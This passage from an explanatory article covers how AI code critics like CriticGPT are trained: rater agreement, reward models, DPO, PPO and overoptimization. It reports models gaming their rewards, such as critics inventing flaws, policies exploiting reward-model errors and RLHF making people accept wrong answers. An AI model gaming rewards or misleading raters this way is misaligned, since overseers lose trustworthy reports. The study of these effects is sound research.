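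The rubrics' weak result may be partly due to the particular checklists used. The instructions varied qualities such as nuance and depth of analysis, which a list of required points may not capture. Two texts of different quality received the same score on about three-quarters of the individual criteria.

Much of the lawyers' preference for the better texts was associated with length. Yang and colleagues repeated 300 comparisons after regenerating the weaker text to reverse which text was longer. They estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the preference above chance, assuming that extra length helps a good text as much as brevity hurts it. Length may be a fair sign of quality in legal work, where thoroughness takes space. But if the preference for length is only a bias that most lawyers share, pooling more of their judgements will preserve it.

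*UICrit* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a small study of critiques of mobile app screens, also found more agreement on comparisons than on separate scores. Six design experts first marked individual comments as valid, partly valid or invalid. For each screen, they then ranked three sets of comments, one from human designers and two from Google's Gemini model with different prompts. Agreement on the individual comments was 0.29 on Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure similar to alpha. The paper reports an agreement score of 0.55 for the rankings but doesn't name the measure.

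The study covered only six screens and 60 comments, and the three sets differed widely in quality. The experts ranked the human comments above those from the better Gemini prompt 81% of the time. Raters agree more easily on a ranking when the items differ clearly in quality. CriticGPT's raters often compared critiques from similar models, which were probably closer in quality. They may therefore have found ranking harder than the design experts did.

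### When disagreement is error and when it is taste

Raters sometimes disagree about facts, such as whether the list function crashes when `n` is zero. A rater who believes critique B's false claim about this has made a mistake, which better checking can correct. Raters can also disagree about whether that claim should count against B more than a nitpick counts against D. This is partly a matter of taste, and differences in taste will remain unless the developer decides how much each quality should count.

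Agreement figures alone can't separate the two. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes 5,651 comparisons of research reports, each judged by three experts. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and the paper treats this as a practical upper limit on how well a model trained on their choices can predict them. Whether that is right depends on why the experts disagreed:

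- Suppose 43% of the pairs have a clear winner and the experts split evenly on the rest. They would agree about 71% of the time, and no model could match an expert's choice more often than that.
- Suppose instead that every pair has a better report and each expert independently picks it 83% of the time. They would again agree about 71% of the time, but a perfect model would match each expert 83% of the time.

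Three judgements per pair are too few to distinguish independent mistakes by raters from a mixture of pairs with clear winners and pairs that split raters evenly, but ten would show a difference. Independent mistakes would mostly produce splits of around eight to two, while the mixture would produce many unanimous votes and many close ones.

Another approach is to read the texts and work out why people disagreed. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this for two collections of human preferences between chatbot answers, sorting the causes into ten categories. One disagreement could have several causes. The length and level of detail of the answers played a part in 38% of disagreements in one collection and 44% in the other. Errors in an answer, which some people may have missed or considered less serious, played a part in 14% and 24%.

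Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes. However, they inferred the causes from the texts and agreed only moderately with each other about them. Preferences probably explain less of the disagreement about critiques of code, because most complaints about a program are either true or false, whereas chatbot users ask for recipes and poems as well as facts. Raters' tastes will still differ, with some preferring a short critique that names one serious bug and others a longer one that covers more.

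In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of carelessness in how people read. They paid 300 people to choose the more helpful of two chatbot answers, with three people judging each of 1,000 pairs. The text was blurred except around the mouse pointer, so the researchers could record what each person read and for how long. Alpha was 0.25, which corresponds to agreement of about 62%.

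People who disagreed skipped no more of the text than people who agreed. They read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315, and were more likely to go back and forth between the two answers, which looks more like hesitation over a close choice than carelessness. But people often stopped before the end of an answer, especially the one they rejected, and a rater who did this with a critique could miss a valid point near the end.

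When the experts who rated philosophical critiques for Cooper and colleagues gave very different scores, they discussed their reasons. A rater who had overlooked something, such as another way to read the argument, could add a revised rating and note why. The original rating stayed in the data. Differences that remain after such a discussion are less likely to come from an oversight.

Published examples show that experts can agree closely even on philosophy. One example is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critique objected that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection sounds plausible but is wrong, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts rated the critique's strength at 0, 0 and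 0.10 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, rated it at 0.9.

In another example, four experts rated a critique of the claim that approval voting, in which people can vote for several candidates, removes the need for strategic voting. Their scores for strength ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall scores ranged only from 0.27 to 0.35. They differed more about how to describe the critique's merits than about how good it was. These experts typically spent 5–15 minutes on a short argument and its critique, and several of them had designed the rating scheme. Ordinary raters may therefore not agree as closely.

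Trębacz and colleagues hired very experienced software engineers to evaluate comments from OpenAI's later code reviewer. The engineers found it hard to tell whether comments were correct on code they had not written and did not maintain. Trębacz also described several comments on familiar code that seemed wrong at first but proved right after an hour of investigation. OpenAI now also tracks whether developers change their code in response to a comment.

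CriticGPT's raters faced the same difficulty with any complaint that wasn't about a planted bug. Two raters with less than an hour to spare could both have rejected a correct comment like the ones Trębacz described. They would have agreed with each other, and the reward model would have learned to penalise a correct critique.

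## Fitting the reward model to the rankings

A ranking records a rater's order of preference among four critiques, but reinforcement learning needs a score for every critique the critic writes, including the many that no rater will see. The reward model supplies this score. It is a language model modified to take a question, an answer and a critique as input and return a single number instead of text.

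### From rankings to scores

Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the scores of two critiques into the probability that a rater prefers one to the other:

P(c₁ preferred to c₂) = σ(r(c₁) − r(c₂))

Here r(c) is the score of critique c, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two critiques have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring critique a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance.

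Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. It does so by lowering this loss for each pair:

loss = −ln σ(r(preferred critique) − r(rejected critique))

McAleese and colleagues state only that their reward model learns to predict the overall rankings, so CriticGPT's exact loss is unknown. The Bradley–Terry loss is the standard choice. For example, *Beyond Correct Patches* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a reward model that scores feedback on faulty code.

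Suppose a rater ranks four critiques of the list function from best to worst as A, D, B, C, which gives six pairs. Early in training, the reward model might give B the highest score, perhaps because B makes two confident claims. In this invented example, the scores are 0.6 for A, 1.0 for B, −0.4 for C and 0.8 for D.

| Rater's choice | Gap in score | Probability of that choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
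| A over D | −0.2 | 45% | 0.80 |
| A over B | −0.4 | 40% | 0.91 |
| A over C | 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 |
| D over B | −0.2 | 45% | 0.80 |
| D over C | 1.2 | 77% | 0.26 |
| B over C | 1.4 | 80% | 0.22 |

For A over B, the score gap is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4. The logistic function turns this into a probability of 0.40, so the loss is −ln 0.40, or about 0.91. If the scores of A and B were swapped, the loss would be 0.51.

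Each pair pushes its two scores apart with a strength of one minus the probability in the table. The push is 0.60 for A over B, which the model ranks in the wrong order, and 0.20 for B over C, which it already ranks correctly. In total, A rises by 1.42 and D by 0.23, while B falls by 0.95 and C by 0.70. B falls even though it beat C, because its score was too high compared with A and D. In practice, training changes the network's weights, not the scores directly, so the scores of similar critiques of other programs change too.

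The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. Raters also compare only critiques of the same answer. The rankings therefore don't directly show whether a good critique of the list function deserves a higher score than a good critique of some other program. Even so, the scores seem somewhat comparable across answers. When McAleese and colleagues used them to decide which ChatGPT answers people should recheck, answers with high-scoring critiques were more likely to contain a real problem, and those critiques contained fewer hallucinations.

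### What CriticGPT's reward model learned from

CriticGPT, ChatGPT and their reward models all started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model's weights), so they may share blind spots. If the original model could not follow a piece of code, the critic might make a false claim about it that the reward model fails to penalise.

McAleese and colleagues trained the reward model on all of their critique comparisons and on as much of ChatGPT's data as their computing budget allowed. They tuned this mixture to perform well on a validation set of critique comparisons. Data about ordinary answers can teach a reward model to recognise clear and accurate writing, but it may also teach preferences that suit a chatbot better than a code reviewer. The paper does not measure either effect.

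The researchers merged critique comparisons from several months of work, covering many versions and sizes of model, into one training set. The reward model therefore learns from critiques of widely varying quality. Older critiques are less useful for telling apart the newest critic's best critiques, which may differ in subtler ways. Changes in the raters' generosity over those months matter less, because each comparison comes from one person at one time.

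The paper gives the size of the critique data in tokens:

| | Questions | Answers | Models' critiques | Raters' critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched code, total | 528,000 | 1.8 million | 5.2 million | none |
| Untouched code, average | 92 | 313 | 226 | none |
| Code with planted bugs, total | 799,000 | 2.9 million | 6.8 million | 916,000 |
| Code with planted bugs, average | 110 | 396 | 310 | 126 |

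Dividing the totals by the averages gives about 23,000 critiques of untouched code, or four per answer. For code with planted bugs, it gives about 22,000 critiques by models, or three per answer, and 7,300 by raters, or one per answer. If one rater ranked each set of four, there were about 78,000 pairs for training the reward model. These pairs are not independent, because a rater who misjudges one critique can get up to three pairs wrong.

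Answers with planted bugs make up about 56% of the total, less than the "large majority" of the training data that McAleese and colleagues mention in their text.

### One overall rating or a weighted sum

The reward model learns only from the overall rating. McAleese and colleagues could instead have trained a model to predict the answers to the other five questions and combined the predictions with fixed weights. Leaving out concision, a simple version is:

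reward = reference bug + comprehensiveness − n × nitpick − f × fake problem

The weights n and f determine how much a nitpick and a fake problem cost. With the invented scores from the rating form, the four critiques get:

- A: 14 − n − f
- B: 14 − n − 7f
- C: 2 − 7n − f
- D: 14 − 7n − f

D beats B whenever f is greater than n, that is, when a false claim is penalized more than a nitpick. B beats C whenever f is less than n + 2. With n = 0.5 and f = 1, the order is A, D, B, C, which matches the rater's ranking. With f = 3, C moves above B, and a critic would score higher for two nitpicks than for finding the bug and making one false claim.

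With a weighted sum of separate ratings, the developer explicitly sets how much each quality of a critique counts and can change the weights later without going back to the raters. With a single overall rating, each rater decides this privately, and the reward model learns a blend of their decisions. If raters became harsher about false claims halfway through the project, nobody would see the change in the reward.

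But the sum treats the form's answers as quantities, which they aren't. It would count an "unsure" about fake problems half as much as a definite report of them, and would penalize one false claim as much as five. It would also ignore severity, which only the overall rating can reflect. Untouched code, which has no reference bug, would need a different formula.

Keeping the separate questions out of the reward also makes them more useful as a check. If a critic trains directly on a score for fake problems, a better score may only mean that its false claims have become harder to spot. The check is still not independent, because the same people answer all six questions on one form. For most of the project, the researchers mainly measured progress by whether critics caught planted bugs, so that question probably influenced which versions they kept.

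A developer could get some of the benefits of both by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the overall rankings, using a weighted sum of the other scores as r. The fitted weights would show how raters weighed false claims against missed bugs. Choices the weights could not explain would reflect something else, such as severity, style or noise. The CriticGPT paper does not include this analysis.

### Letting a model pick the better critique

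Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, keep the reward model but replace the raters. In their method, MultiCritique, four language models criticise the same answer, each producing a list of comments about separate flaws. GPT-4 then sorts every comment into one of seven categories, and each category carries a penalty that people set in advance:

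| GPT-4's verdict on the comment | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Accurate, with a helpful suggestion | 0 |
| Wrong about how severe the flaw is | 1 |
| Reasonable suggestion that would not help | 1 |
| Wrong type of flaw | 2 |
| Inaccurate description of the flaw | 4 |
| Bad suggestion | 4 |
| No flaw in the quoted passage | 5 |

A critique's total is the sum of the penalties for its comments. Two critiques become a training pair only if their totals differ by more than 5.

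On the list function, A would score 0 and B would score 5 for its false claim about a crash. If the complaints about the name and the missing comment count as unhelpful suggestions, D scores 1 and C scores 2. C therefore ranks above B, the reverse of the rater's order, because missing a bug carries no penalty. None of the six pairs has a gap above 5, so the reward model would learn nothing from this example. The threshold removes pairs with similar scores, where GPT-4's sorting is least reliable, but these are also the cases where a critic has to weigh one fault against another.

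Lan and colleagues account for missed bugs in two other ways. First, GPT-4 combines the good comments from all four critiques into a fifth, fuller one, which automatically scores 0. Second, the researchers test each pair by having four small models each revise the answer eight times per critique. An existing reward model scores the revisions, except on mathematics problems, where an exact check of the answer replaces it. The pair stays in the data only if the preferred critique led to better revisions.

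If a person had ranked a list of nitpicks above a critique that found the bug, the test would probably remove that pair, since revisions based on the nitpicks would leave the bug in place. But it would not reverse the ranking, so the reward model still wouldn't learn that the nitpicks were worse.

The 19,700 remaining pairs train a reward model with a variant of the Bradley–Terry loss. With P as the probability that the model assigns to the correct choice, the loss is:

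−(1 − 2 × max(0, P − ½))² ln P

The squared factor is 1 when the model ranks a pair the wrong way round and shrinks towards 0 as the model becomes confident in the right choice. In the earlier table, the loss for A over C would fall from 0.31 to 0.09, while the loss for A over B would stay at 0.91. Training then concentrates on pairs the model gets wrong, so mislabelled pairs do more harm.

On the *CriticEval* benchmark, where GPT-4 graded critiques from 1 to 10, the critic's score rose from 5.71 before reinforcement learning to 6.07 after it. When the researchers left out the test of revisions and trained the reward model on the unfiltered pairs, the critic scored 4.84, lower than before reinforcement learning. However, GPT-4 both sorted the training comments and graded the results, and it may have missed the same mistakes each time.

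People contributed to the preference data only by defining the categories and setting the penalties. Lan and colleagues put the cost at $0.29 per example, compared with about $8 for a human-written critique. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) derives a critique's reward entirely from preferences between the revised answers.

### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the critic on pairs of critiques without a separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. RLHF usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from the starting model. The ideal critic under this objective writes each critique with a probability π(c) proportional to π₀(c) × e^(r(c)/β), where π₀(c) is the starting model's probability. Solving for the reward gives:

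r(c) = β ln(π(c) / π₀(c)) + constant

The constant is the same for every critique of a given answer, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference between two scores. What remains is a loss that contains only the critic's own probabilities:

loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − β ln(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)))

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made critique D 20 times as likely as before and critique B a fifth as likely. The ratio of these changes is 100, and 0.1 × ln 100 is about 0.46. The formula then gives a 61% chance that a rater prefers D, and a loss of 0.49.

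DPO is simpler to run than PPO, the algorithm used to train CriticGPT, but in its usual form it uses a fixed set of pairs and doesn't generate new critiques during training. It also doesn't produce the separate scoring model that CriticGPT's search procedure, FSBS, uses to evaluate new critiques.

Wong, Bhandari and colleagues explain in *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025) that Meta chose DPO for its code review system to avoid training a reward model on so little data. Developers were also less willing to compare two reviews than to comment on one, so they gave a thumbs up or down, with a written reason, to each issue that an early version of the system raised on about 1,500 code changes. The researchers filtered this feedback and trained a Llama model on it to score issues from 0 to 10. They then paired issues whose scores differed enough, which gave 8,400 training pairs.

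The judge was not very accurate. It matched the developers' ratings on 62% of 200 reviews, half rated thumbs up and half thumbs down, compared with 56% for the same model without this training. DPO raised the issue finder's precision from 11.1% to 13.5% and its recall from 7.6% to 9.3%. The precision and recall figures come from a small test set built from issues found by other companies' models, so they may understate how many valid issues the system found.

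Wong and colleagues paired only issues of the same type, such as two complaints about duplicated logic. Their data can show which complaint is better founded but not which kind of complaint matters more. For the list function, they would never pair the complaint about the shared list with the one about the name, a comparison that CriticGPT's raters make routinely.

*Improving the Validity of Automatically Generated Feedback via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies DPO to feedback for students. It ranks the messages in each pair by their rubric scores and drops ties. Other pairs contrast the feedback written for a student's wrong answer with feedback written for a different wrong answer to the same question. The two messages often share variables and numbers, so the model has to learn to judge whether a comment fits that student's answer.

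Fang and colleagues combine DPO with a reward model because, they object, DPO treats narrow and clear wins alike. They take the difference between the reward model's scores for the two texts, multiply it by a fixed weight, and add the result inside the logistic function. They expect clear wins to produce larger updates, but their published formula does the opposite, because adding a larger number lowers the loss and shrinks the update. If the two texts otherwise score equally, adding 2 reduces the factor that scales the update from 0.50 to 0.12.

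In 4,000 three-way choices, 200 developers picked the method's feedback 54% of the time, compared with about 23% each for standard DPO and the untrained model. People played little part in creating the training data. GPT-4 scored each piece of feedback on seven qualities, and people reviewed 100 of the scored examples. Feedback could count as preferred only if its average score was at least 4 out of 5 and it had a corrected program that passed its tests.

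### Making human critiques go further

In some newer methods, people write critiques and a model extends them to data that has none. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* applies this to critics that compare two answers and end with a verdict. Rewarding only the verdict is risky, because a critic can be right half the time by guessing. A flawed critique accompanied 26% of the correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both 2025 models.

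Human critiques make these flaws easier to detect. On 49 labelled examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged whether a critique was sound 73% of the time by itself, and 92% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique.

The method turns such comparisons into targets for a scoring model called MetaRM. A critique's target is 0 if its verdict is wrong and 1 if it is right, plus a bonus if its main points sufficiently match the human critique. MetaRM learns to predict the target by minimising the squared error:

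loss = (predicted score − target)²

Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, these scores have a fixed zero, so a developer can compare them across answers. MetaRM then scores critiques of answers that no person has criticised. The researchers keep updating it while the critic trains, because its predictions become less accurate as the critic's writing changes.

*EnGRICH*, a later method, extends the criteria behind human critiques instead of a single score. Its training set has 60,000 pairs of answers, of which 12,000 come with a human critique and the rest only with a label for the better answer. A large model turns each human critique into a checklist. A smaller model learns to write such checklists from the question and the two answers alone, and another checks whether a critique covers each point correctly, omits it or gets it wrong. With m, u and e as the number of points in each group, the critique's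 score is:

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

This differs from the F1 calculation described earlier because claims about anything not on the checklist do not count. If the checklist for the list function contained only the shared list, critiques A, B and D would all score 1, despite B's false claim about a crash, and C would score 0.

The checklist writer keeps learning on pairs without human critiques, through a reward with the same form as Bradley–Terry. A checklist gets a higher reward if it scores critiques that reach the correct verdict above those that don't. This is weaker guidance than a human critique, since a critique can reach the right verdict for bad reasons, but it still reduced unreliable critiques. In a test with the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3, 17% of correct verdicts came with an unreliable critique, compared with 23% when the checklist writer stopped learning after the human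 critiques and 26% when the critic received no reward for its checklist score. GPT-5.5 judged reliability by comparing the critiques with human ones.

In mathematics, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, fit a reward directly to experts' judgements of critiques. Their critic lists the problems in a proof and grades the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, its reward depended only on matching an expert's grade, so it could earn full marks on a flawed proof while inventing the flaws. Experts then scored the critiques themselves, also as 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the problems were real and justified the grade. A second model learned to predict these scores, and the critic's reward became:

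reward = format × (1 − |critic's grade − expert's grade|) × critique quality

The format term is 1 if the critique follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. Because the terms are multiplied, a correct grade gets no reward if the critique's quality is 0. In CriticGPT's overall rating, by contrast, catching the bug can partly make up for a false claim.

The average quality of critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the grades. The same model supplied the reward and measured this improvement, so the true gain may be smaller. For the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues stopped using experts to grade new proofs. Instead, the critic examined each proof several times, and repeated checks of its complaints decided the grade.

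In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), experts mark the errors in each proof, and a language model rewards the critic for finding those errors. The model is told to follow the experts' marks and not to grade the proof again. The experts never have to judge a critique, but the reward depends on their having found the errors first.

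## Training the critic against the reward model

Once a reward model can score any critique, the critic can be trained without raters. The critic writes critiques of stored answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the critic to make high-scoring critiques more likely. Raters then judge the trained critic's critiques, and their new rankings can be used to train the next reward model.

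### One training step

The usual procedure comes from InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Each prompt gets one response and one reward, and then the episode ends. For a critic, a step looks like this:

1. Draw a question and an answer from the training set, such as the request for `n` lists and the broken function `return [[]] * n`.
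2. Let the critic write a critique, choosing each token at random according to its current probabilities.
3. Score the finished critique with the reward model.
4. Subtract a penalty if the critique is now much more likely than it was under the starting model.
5. Compare the result with the score that another network, the value function, expected. If the critique did better than expected, make its tokens more likely. If it did worse, make them less likely.

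Suppose the value function predicts a score of 1.0 for this answer. A critique that points out the shared list gets 1.8 after the penalty, so it has an advantage of 0.8 and becomes more likely. A critique that only criticizes the name `n_lists` gets −0.5, so it has an advantage of −1.5 and becomes less likely.

A single score is a noisy guide, so PPO limits how much the critic can change at once. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) does this with a clipped objective. If A is the advantage and u is a token's new probability divided by its probability when the critic wrote it, PPO maximises:

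min(u × A, clip(u, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function keeps u between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With a typical ε of 0.2 and a positive advantage, the objective stops increasing once the token is 20% more likely. The critic then has to write new critiques and get new scores before training can raise the token's probability further.

### The objective and the penalty for drifting

Over many steps, the standard aim is to maximise:

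E[r(c)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E[r(c)] is the average reward of the critiques that the critic writes. The second term is the penalty for drifting that DPO also builds on, with the same β and π₀. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(c)/π₀(c)) over the critic's own critiques. For a single critique, the reward after the penalty is:

r(c) − β ln(π(c) / π₀(c))

Suppose β is 0.1. The critique about the shared list scores 1.8, and the critic is now 20 times as likely to write it as it was at the start. The penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or 0.3, which leaves 1.5. Another critique makes several alarming but vague claims, and the reward model overrates it at 2.0. The starting model would hardly ever have written it, and the critic is now 3,000 times as likely to do so. Its penalty is 0.8, which leaves 1.2, so the better critique ends up with the higher score.

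Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that the penalty keeps the model's text within the range where the reward model is valid and preserves some variety in what the model writes. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used such a penalty in 2026. *SWE-Critix* (2026), which trains a model to judge the work of coding agents, has the same objective but takes its reward from unit tests.

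McAleese and colleagues do not give CriticGPT's training objective or a value for β. They describe a pipeline similar to ChatGPT's and cite Ziegler and colleagues for the PPO step, so they probably used the standard objective.

### When a higher reward stops helping

A reward model only approximates what raters prefer, and a critic trained against it for long enough will learn to exploit its errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised language models against the smaller ones.

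The large model's score, the "true" reward in this experiment, rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, this formula fitted the results of reinforcement learning:

true reward = d(a − b ln d)

Here *a* controls the early gains and *b* controls how soon they reverse. Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. CriticGPT's reward model had far more, roughly 78,000 pairs of critiques.

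In these experiments, the widely used KL penalty protected no better than stopping training early. For a given amount of drift, the true reward was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

More recent work ties the useful amount of drift to the amount of human data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to:

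√min(ln M, K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K passes about ln M, further drift brings no more real improvement and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Because this limit grows with the logarithm of M, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the attainable gain by only about 12%. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with methods that select or reweight a model's existing outputs, so it may be less accurate for PPO.

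Another remedy is to keep collecting judgements as the model changes. Ziegler and colleagues did this for summaries of Reddit posts, and raters preferred the resulting model's summaries 71% of the time over those from a model whose reward model was trained only on judgements of the starting model's summaries. CriticGPT's data has a similar advantage, because its raters compared critiques from many successive versions of the critic.

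### CriticGPT's training run

McAleese and colleagues wanted to know how much training on critiques adds, so they kept their methods close to ChatGPT's. The two main differences at this stage were that CriticGPT's fine-tuning used less compute and that its prompts were all critique requests from the reward model's dataset.

The critic was trained on the same roughly 13,000 answers whose critiques people had ranked. This probably made the reward model's scores more reliable, since its training data included good and bad critiques of each answer. But it also meant that the critic trained mostly on planted bugs.

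### Turning preferences into Elo scores

To compare finished critics, raters again judged four critiques side by side. The researchers summarised these judgements with Elo scores, a system best known from chess. Each critic gets one number, R, and the probability that a rater prefers critic A's critique to critic B's is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to a win rate of 64%, 200 points to 76% and 300 points to 85%. Elo uses the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, with about 174 points to one unit of reward. An Elo score describes a critic's average performance, while a reward score describes one critique.

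A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. The researchers estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the comparisons.

### How CriticGPT performed

The name "CriticGPT" covers two versions in these results. One is the critic straight after reinforcement learning. The other adds the search procedure, FSBS.

| Comparison | Bugs | Version of CriticGPT | Result |
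|---|---|---|---|
| Model critiques and human critiques | Planted | With search | Raters preferred the model's in over 80% of comparisons |
| CriticGPT and human critiques | Natural | With search | CriticGPT won 62.8% (60.5–65.1%) |
| CriticGPT and ChatGPT | Natural | With search | CriticGPT won 62.7% (59.6–65.8%) |
| CriticGPT and larger models without critique training | Planted | Reinforcement learning only | Matching it would take about 30 times the pretraining compute |
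| CriticGPT and a ChatGPT trained with similar compute | Natural | Reinforcement learning only | CriticGPT had higher precision and higher recall |

The ranges in brackets are 69% confidence intervals, which are about half as wide as the more common 95% intervals. The 95% intervals would be roughly 58% to 67% for the comparison with people and 57% to 69% for the comparison with ChatGPT. Both exclude 50%, so CriticGPT's lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

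The people in these comparisons were experienced but not exceptional. They reported a median of five years with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per critique. McAleese and colleagues say the people did worse than the models mainly because they made fewer comments, but also because they sometimes didn't know a particular library and some of the planted bugs were hard to find.

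ChatGPT, prompted but not trained to write critiques, also beat the human critiques on planted bugs, so some of the 80% reflects what GPT-4-era models could already do. On natural bugs, CriticGPT's win rates against ChatGPT and against the human reviewers are nearly identical, each equivalent to a lead of about 90 Elo points. If Elo differences add as the formula assumes, ChatGPT and the human reviewers were about level on natural bugs, and CriticGPT's lead came from its training and the search.

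CriticGPT's margin over people was smaller on natural bugs than on planted ones, for at least two reasons. Someone had already noticed every natural bug in the test, so these bugs were easier for people to find, and CriticGPT had trained mostly on planted bugs.

Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught far more planted bugs than people did, and CriticGPT caught more than ChatGPT. The researchers published the catch rates as charts without printed values, but the models' rates appear to be about 70% to 80%.

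They do give one figure for unusually deceptive cases. They trained separate classifiers to detect tampered code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. The critics evidently did not rely on the same clues as the classifier.

### What training was worth in compute

Another way to get a better critic is to use a larger model. To compare the two options, McAleese and colleagues trained critics of many sizes, from a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute up to the full amount. At each size, raters preferred the trained critic to a ChatGPT model that was only prompted, and the trained critic missed fewer planted bugs.

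Larger models without critique training also missed fewer bugs. The researchers extended that trend beyond their largest model and estimated that matching CriticGPT would take about 30 times as much pretraining compute. They call this extrapolation naive, and it applies only to planted bugs, the kind CriticGPT was trained on most. On natural bugs, CriticGPT without search could be less comprehensive than the production version of ChatGPT, so critique training must have saved much less compute there.

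Part of that shortfall may come from unequal training, because the production ChatGPT had received far more data and compute. The researchers therefore trained another ChatGPT on a subset of its usual data, with a duration and settings closer to CriticGPT's, and used the saved version that caught the most planted bugs in validation. CriticGPT's critiques of natural bugs were still more comprehensive than this model's and had fewer nitpicks and hallucinated problems. This is the best evidence that the critique data was useful, since the two models had similar resources and CriticGPT had trained on few natural bugs.

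Specialised training still helped the much stronger models of 2025. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the changed lines of code, it found many important problems but raised many false alarms. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, it found more important problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training specifically for code review improved its reviews further.

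### Judges from the same pool

The judges in these comparisons came from the same pool of raters whose preferences CriticGPT had learned to satisfy. This overlap is a problem even when people don't judge their own critiques.

Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous". For example, after training on 60,000 human judgements, their own summarizer mostly copied whole sentences from the text. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the researchers suspected that some raters checked for copied sentences as a shortcut to judging accuracy. Raters from the company that supplied the judgements preferred the model's output even to summaries written by people. This preference shows that the model learned what the raters rewarded, which may differ from summarizing well.

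A critic could win the same way, by giving confident warnings about a library that raters do not know. The risk is greatest for overall preference and smaller for catch rates, because raters have a description of the bug when they judge whether a critique caught it.

Testing with new raters provides a partial check. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by raters in the remaining group. New raters also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. The CriticGPT paper reports no such test. Even a good result would rule out only the quirks of individual raters, since people with similar backgrounds and instructions can share blind spots.

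In experiments by Wen and colleagues, RLHF made people more likely to accept wrong answers. The researchers also tried rewarding models only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the models had no incentive to explain themselves convincingly, and people often chose "unsure". Approval can therefore rise or fall without a matching change in correctness, and a win rate measures only approval.

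Later work on critics adds measures that do not depend on raters' opinions. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests whether a critique helps a model fix its program. On a set of competition problems, the share of programs that passed rose from 11.76% after one round of critique and revision to 15.15% after three. Trębacz and colleagues report that developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the comments from OpenAI's deployed code reviewer. That figure still depends on human judgement, because a developer can act on a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one, but these developers have to keep working with the code afterwards.

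## Balancing missed errors against false alarms

A critic can catch more bugs by making more complaints, but it then also produces more nitpicks and hallucinated problems. McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. Someone therefore has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each additional bug caught.

In CriticGPT's training, the raters decide through their overall rankings, and PPO then pushes the critic towards whatever length earns the most reward. A small change in the raters' priorities can change that length a lot. Take the earlier example, in which each comment has a 20% chance of describing the planted bug and a 10% chance of being false. Suppose a critique earns 1 point for catching the bug and loses h points if it makes at least one false claim. With k comments, its expected score is:

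(1 − 0.8^k) − h(1 − 0.9^k)

The best length is 12 comments if h is 0.5, six if h is 1, and three if h is 1.5.

CriticGPT's training made it cautious. On natural bugs, the version without search wrote much more precise critiques than ChatGPT, and McAleese and colleagues think this caution is part of the reason its critiques could be less comprehensive.

That caution won't suit everyone. Someone checking software for a medical device will accept many false alarms to avoid missing a bug, while someone trying out a short script will not. To change the balance through the rankings, a developer would have to give raters new instructions, collect new comparisons and retrain the critic.

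### How Force Sampling Beam Search works

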